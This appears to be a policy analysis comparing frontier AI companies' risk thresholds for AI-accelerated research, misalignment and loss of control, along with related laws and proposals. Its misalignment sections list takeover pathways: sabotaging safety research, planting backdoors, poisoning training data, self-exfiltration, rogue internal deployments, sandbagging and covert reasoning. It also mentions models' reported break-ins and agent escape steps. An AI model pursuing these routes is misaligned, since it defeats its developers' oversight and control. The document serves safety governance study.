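Only the 2025 policy derives a number. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computing power used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, that better algorithms had the effect of multiplying it by another 2.8 a year, and that improvements after the main training had the effect of multiplying it by 3. Together these multiply to about 35-fold growth a year in "effective compute". Two years of that growth in a single year would be 35², or roughly 1,200-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.

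The threshold is less precise than it looks because the 3-fold figure was an informal estimate. If the true figure were 2, annual growth would be about 24-fold and the threshold would fall to about 550. More importantly, Anthropic did not explain why the danger should begin at two years of progress in one year, rather than at 18 months or four years.

The lower of the two 2025 levels, called AI R&D-4, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than the company would like. Anthropic had already promised to write a report on sabotage risk for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the level. Two weeks after that determination, version 3.0 dropped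 the level, which had lasted less than a year.

That was probably an improvement, because an argument about sabotage addresses the main danger directly. Anthropic had explained in 2025 that the threat models behind AI R&D-4 mostly involved an AI sabotaging the company from inside, and generally did not depend on anyone stealing the model's weights. Yet one of the two safeguards it required was a security standard against theft.

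### What counts as a doubling

Version 3.4 offers two ways to meet the AI research threshold. The first is a model that could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to observe or expect AI capabilities improving at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, and also at twice the fastest rate they ever reached over three or more model generations without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues.

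In Anthropic's example, baseline progress is a ninefold improvement, from three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient. Doubling that rate of progress would give an 81-fold (9²) improvement in the same period.

The July revision clarifies that AI does not cross the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI exactly makes up the loss, then AI has doubled the rate of progress but the observed rate is unchanged. Anthropic excludes this case because the two effects might continue to cancel out. It wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, the process behind an intelligence explosion, and concedes that this has been hard to turn into a working definition.

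The reasoning is sound for that danger but fits the sabotage route less well, because a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress. The company's models would have the access and trust that Alex, the AI in Cotra's 2022 account, uses against its developer, and the AI research threshold would not reflect this.

### Meeting a threshold by forecast

In its August 2026 Risk Report, covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold. Webull reports that the company was less confident than before, partly because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives results from a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Claude Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased model called Model 2 scored 62.8%. The policy sets no pass mark for any test.

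According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR reviewed an unredacted version of the report and calculated that Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the example with a ninefold baseline, that would mean 76-fold progress instead of 81-fold, a difference that no existing measure of AI progress can reliably detect. Mowshowitz notes that one estimate of Anthropic's acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included more recent internal models.

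Experts looking at much the same evidence disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed it, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public October assessment that Anthropic had crossed it. If careful readers cannot agree on whether a company has crossed a threshold, the threshold's wording is not precise enough to trigger anything automatically.

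On 9 November 2026, Anthropic said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner reports that the next day Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The statements are compatible because the first was about a single model and the second was about the company's direction.

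Counting expected progress gives the policy a kind of safety margin. Benchmark scores lag behind the research that produces them, so a company that waits for a doubling to show up in its results will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast without seeing it. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the amount of acceleration Anthropic expects, or a date. METR saw some forecasts, but Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing them.

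Crossing the threshold also triggers fewer binding requirements than the word "threshold" suggests. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments, and a system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It recommends stronger safeguards for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that a developer's models have no dangerous goals, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations alone. It promises to delay development if needed in two situations: when it has a clear lead over its competitors, or when all the relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments and it has fallen behind them. In any other situation it can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

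### A threshold for misaligned models

Anthropic's other threshold for AI acting on its own is much closer to a takeover pathway. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) called it "high-stakes sabotage opportunities", and the company later renamed it "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. A system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

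No test could establish what "moderate" and "plausibly" mean here. But the policy describes the danger well. In the near term, a model used throughout an AI company could manipulate both the training of its successors and the evidence about whether they are safe. *Catastrophic sabotage* describes nearly the same scenario. The threshold depends on how people use a model as well as what it can do, so a model could cross it without becoming more capable if its developer gave it more access.

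The August report goes further and assesses eight pathways, which Mowshowitz lists:

- underperforming across safety research in general;
- undermining particular pieces of safety research;
- planting back doors in code that would help later misaligned models;
- poisoning later models' training data;
- copying itself out of the company and operating autonomously;
- maintaining a rogue deployment inside the company;
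- undermining research at other large AI developers;
- undermining decisions in major governments.

Most of these steps appear in the published takeover accounts. The list ends well before an AI holds power over anyone, which is reasonable for a company that wants to intervene early.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a structured argument that the risk is low. Its main claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting most of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from rarer kinds of misalignment. It also explicitly claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. Barnett and Thiergart complain that evaluators leave this sort of assumption unstated.

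Anthropic accepts that if the claim about covert capabilities is false, many of the other claims fail too. Mowshowitz summarises the evidence for it: models do badly when they have to reason without writing anything down, leave things out of their written reasoning, disguise their actions, or misbehave only at selected moments. The UK AI Security Institute's December findings suggest that at least the first two of these weaknesses are fading. The report's argument would be more useful as a threshold if Anthropic said how well a model would have to do on such tests for the claim to fail.

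Mowshowitz is not persuaded that eight pathways are enough. Ruling out eight dangers that a company has thought about and prepared for is weak evidence about the ones it hasn't, just as a student's marks on practised questions are a poor guide to how they will do in the real exam. Anthropic also relies on noticing misbehaviour in its logs, and Mowshowitz points out that the company did not notice its own models' break-ins until after OpenAI's disclosure.

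Anthropic cited those incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For self-improvement, a model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

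The definition of Critical is precise enough for OpenAI to check afterwards whether it was met. The company's stated concern is that progress could become so fast that people can no longer identify new risks or keep control. The framework doesn't explain why the threshold is five times the 2024 rate. The warning would also come late, because the speed-up must already have lasted for several months. OpenAI acknowledges this by calling it a lagging indicator.

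OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was possible before, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Autonomous replication and adaptation is instead one of several "research categories", along with sandbagging, long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards. OpenAI thinks these could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking, so it studies them without setting High and Critical levels.

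In the takeover accounts, an AI would need most of the abilities in these research categories. OpenAI has a defensible reason for not setting thresholds for them, since a threshold means little if nobody can measure whether a model has reached it. But requiring measurability excludes dangers that are hard to test for, however large they are. The Hugging Face attack also weakens the case for leaving replication and autonomy without thresholds, since OpenAI's agents completed several steps of an escape more than a year after the company had classed these abilities as subjects for research.

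### Google DeepMind

The September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. As in the other frameworks, the danger is a destabilising pace of progress. The framework does not derive the factor of two.

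Google's threshold for manipulation is the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, to the point where severe harm can reasonably be expected. This is hard to test, and Google describes it mainly as a form of misuse, with a person directing the model. OpenAI's policy has no threshold for manipulation, and neither does version 3.4 of Anthropic's. OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in 2025. Anthropic wrote that year that the risk was not well enough understood to include in its commitments, though it has graded models on manipulation in later system cards.

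Google's treatment of misalignment best fits the three tests of a good threshold. The 2025 edition defines the level in terms of situational awareness and stealth, and a model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. Google supports this definition with an argument based on failed tests of stealth and situational awareness. The level is still a judgement, because no number of solved challenges marks the point at which Google could no longer rule out the danger. In 2026, Google moved these abilities into its lower category, which also removed their safety margin.

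### Other developers

A threshold can be precise and still have little to do with takeover. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a risk framework that used a score on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure, as its criterion for loss of control. A model was acceptable if it lied less than half the time. Anyone can check whether a model meets this threshold, but xAI did not explain which pathway to takeover a model that lies 49% of the time could not follow, and it is hard to think of one. A model could also meet the threshold by being honest in nearly every conversation and still deceive people when it mattered.

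For its February 2025 framework, Meta started with catastrophic outcomes, described threat scenarios that could lead to them, and identified what an AI would have to contribute to each scenario. It then set thresholds based on whether a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a scenario. A takeover threshold needs this kind of derivation, but Meta applied it only to hacking and to chemical and biological weapons.

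The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI took a similar approach in their July 2025 framework, but they did include loss of control. The framework defines "red lines" that no developer should cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and both are mostly qualitative. It asks evaluators to consider a model's capability together with its operating environment and the source of the threat.

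| Threshold | Precise enough to test? | Names a pathway? | Argues from a score, with a margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI research (July 2026) | Partly, since it sets a factor of two but no agreed measure | Recursive self-improvement, without later steps | No score, though forecasts provide some margin |
| Anthropic, misalignment (July 2026) | No | Yes, eight in the August report | A structured argument, but no pass marks |
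| OpenAI, self-improvement (April 2025) | "Critical" mostly is, "High" hardly | Loss of oversight through rapid progress | No |
| Google, AI research (September 2025) | Partly | Rapid progress, in general terms | Alert thresholds give a margin, but the level has no derivation |
| Google, misalignment (September 2025) | Partly, through the stealth tests | Yes, covert sabotage | An argument from failed tests, but no fixed score |
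| Google, manipulation (September 2025) | No | Only in general terms | No |
| xAI, loss of control (August 2025) | Yes | No | No |

The thresholds for AI research show most clearly that the step from pathway to number is missing. Anthropic and Google set theirs at a twofold speedup, OpenAI at fivefold, and METR at tenfold. These figures don't directly contradict each other, because METR's is for the speed of researchers and the others are for the speed of progress, each against a different baseline. But all four thresholds guard against roughly the same pathway, and a reader cannot derive any of the numbers from it.

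A developer could derive a threshold from a specific scenario. In *AI 2027*, the factor by which AI speeds up algorithmic progress rises from about 4 to about 50 in roughly half a year. A developer that believed this scenario and needed six months to prepare for a factor of 50 would have to start by the time the factor reached 4. A threshold of 2 would leave some room, and a threshold of 5 would be too late. Someone who expected slower growth could defend a higher threshold. The choice depends on how long safeguards take to build and how quickly the speedup grows, and a company could publish its assumptions about both.

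### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names loss of control as one of four risks that every signatory must assess. It defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Signatories agree to develop scenarios for each risk and to model it with state-of-the-art methods. They must also define measurable risk tiers, justify how they use the tiers to decide what is acceptable, and allow a safety margin for the limits of their tests.

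Formally, then, a developer that signed the code has to answer all three questions about its thresholds. But signatories send their full reasoning to the EU's AI Office and have to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The regulator may therefore know why a company chose a factor of two when the public doesn't. "State of the art" may also be a modest standard here, because Carlucci and colleagues found no established way to divide loss-of-control pathways into steps.

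California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers a similar danger but requires less explanation. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes the risk that a model evades the control of its developer or user and so contributes, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish a framework that includes a description of how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company could meet this requirement even if it had no good reason for choosing its thresholds.

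SB 53 requires a company that makes a material change to its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, and it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That might discourage a company from quietly moving a threshold that a model is about to cross. But Anthropic says it addresses the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents, so the law may not cover the thresholds that attract the most public attention.

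Outside reviewers have noticed how few reasons companies give. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies in its AI Safety Index. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. One reviewer wrote that even these companies usually fail to explain how a given test bears on the risk and what its limits are, and had very little confidence that they would detect dangerous capabilities in time. This criticism now applies less to Anthropic, which has since published much longer arguments, but it still applies to the numbers in most thresholds.

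### Starting from the threat

Some proposals begin with the reasons for a threshold. Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, wrote *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024. He defines a tripwire as a capability that would call for new safeguards because of a specific threat. He pairs tripwires with "limit evals", which are tests hard enough to give direct evidence of whether a model has the capability. For example, if the threat is that a model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the limit eval could test whether amateurs can make a harmless substitute with the model's help.

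Limit evals are expensive, so evaluators would run them only after a model had done well on cheaper tests. This solves part of the problem with proxy tasks, because the cheaper test only has to indicate when to run the realistic one, and nobody has to argue that a multiple-choice score corresponds to a catastrophe. A limit eval for replication might test a model against a bank's fraud team, with the bank's consent. Limit evals for winning over a government or concealing sabotage for a year are much harder to design. Karnofsky presents his tripwires as a starting point for discussion.

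In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Joshua Clymer, who wrote one of the takeover stories, and his colleagues recommend safeguards for when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Each safeguard addresses a problem that this automation could cause. As agents take over the work, people may stop understanding how the company trains and tests its models, so developers should thoroughly understand the details that matter for safety. Agents could use the company's computers for unauthorised training runs, so developers should be able to detect this. If research might soon produce catastrophic capabilities, the company should tell its government quickly and have security good enough to prevent theft of its most important software.

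This proposal usefully explains why each safeguard is there, but "significantly" leaves about as much to judgement as the companies' own wording does. The reasons help to interpret the word. For example, a developer could measure how much of its training code a person still understands, and how long an unauthorised training run would last before anyone noticed, without first agreeing on a rate of AI progress.

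### Judgement or fixed rules

Anthropic has moved steadily from fixed thresholds and tests towards overall judgement. It argues that tests chosen in advance can miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that the most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them beforehand. For the same reason, version 3.0 of its policy replaced specific lists of future safeguards with a requirement for strong arguments. Experience supports much of this. For example, a software benchmark written into a 2023 policy would have saturated long before December 2026, and a score of 95% would no longer have been informative.

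In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) argue that companies should decide how much risk is acceptable and use this to help set their capability thresholds. They recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them directly, because the estimates are still too unreliable.

Critics answer that judgement is least trustworthy when a company most wants to release a model. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find a way round it. Commitments of the form "if this happens, we will do that" were supposed to prevent this. Mowshowitz also expects that a company would treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically had not. He accepts that companies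 sometimes have good reasons to loosen a rule, but wants them to need much stronger reasons than they do now, particularly when a model is about to trigger the rule.

Anthropic itself warns that when arguments replace fixed levels, developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and it wants third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. It has also let outsiders review its own arguments. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR accepted the February 2026 conclusion that the risk was very low but did not think the report adequately supported it. Reviewers can make this kind of judgment only if a company publishes its reasoning, which is an advantage of arguments over bare thresholds.

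Anthropic mostly objects to fixing the tests in advance, so a compromise between the two sides is possible. A company could keep replacing its tests while holding constant the capability level it considers dangerous and the response it requires at that level. It could also apply any relaxed threshold only to models it has not yet started training. The company could then still correct a bad rule, but most of the temptation to change it in order to release a finished model would be gone.
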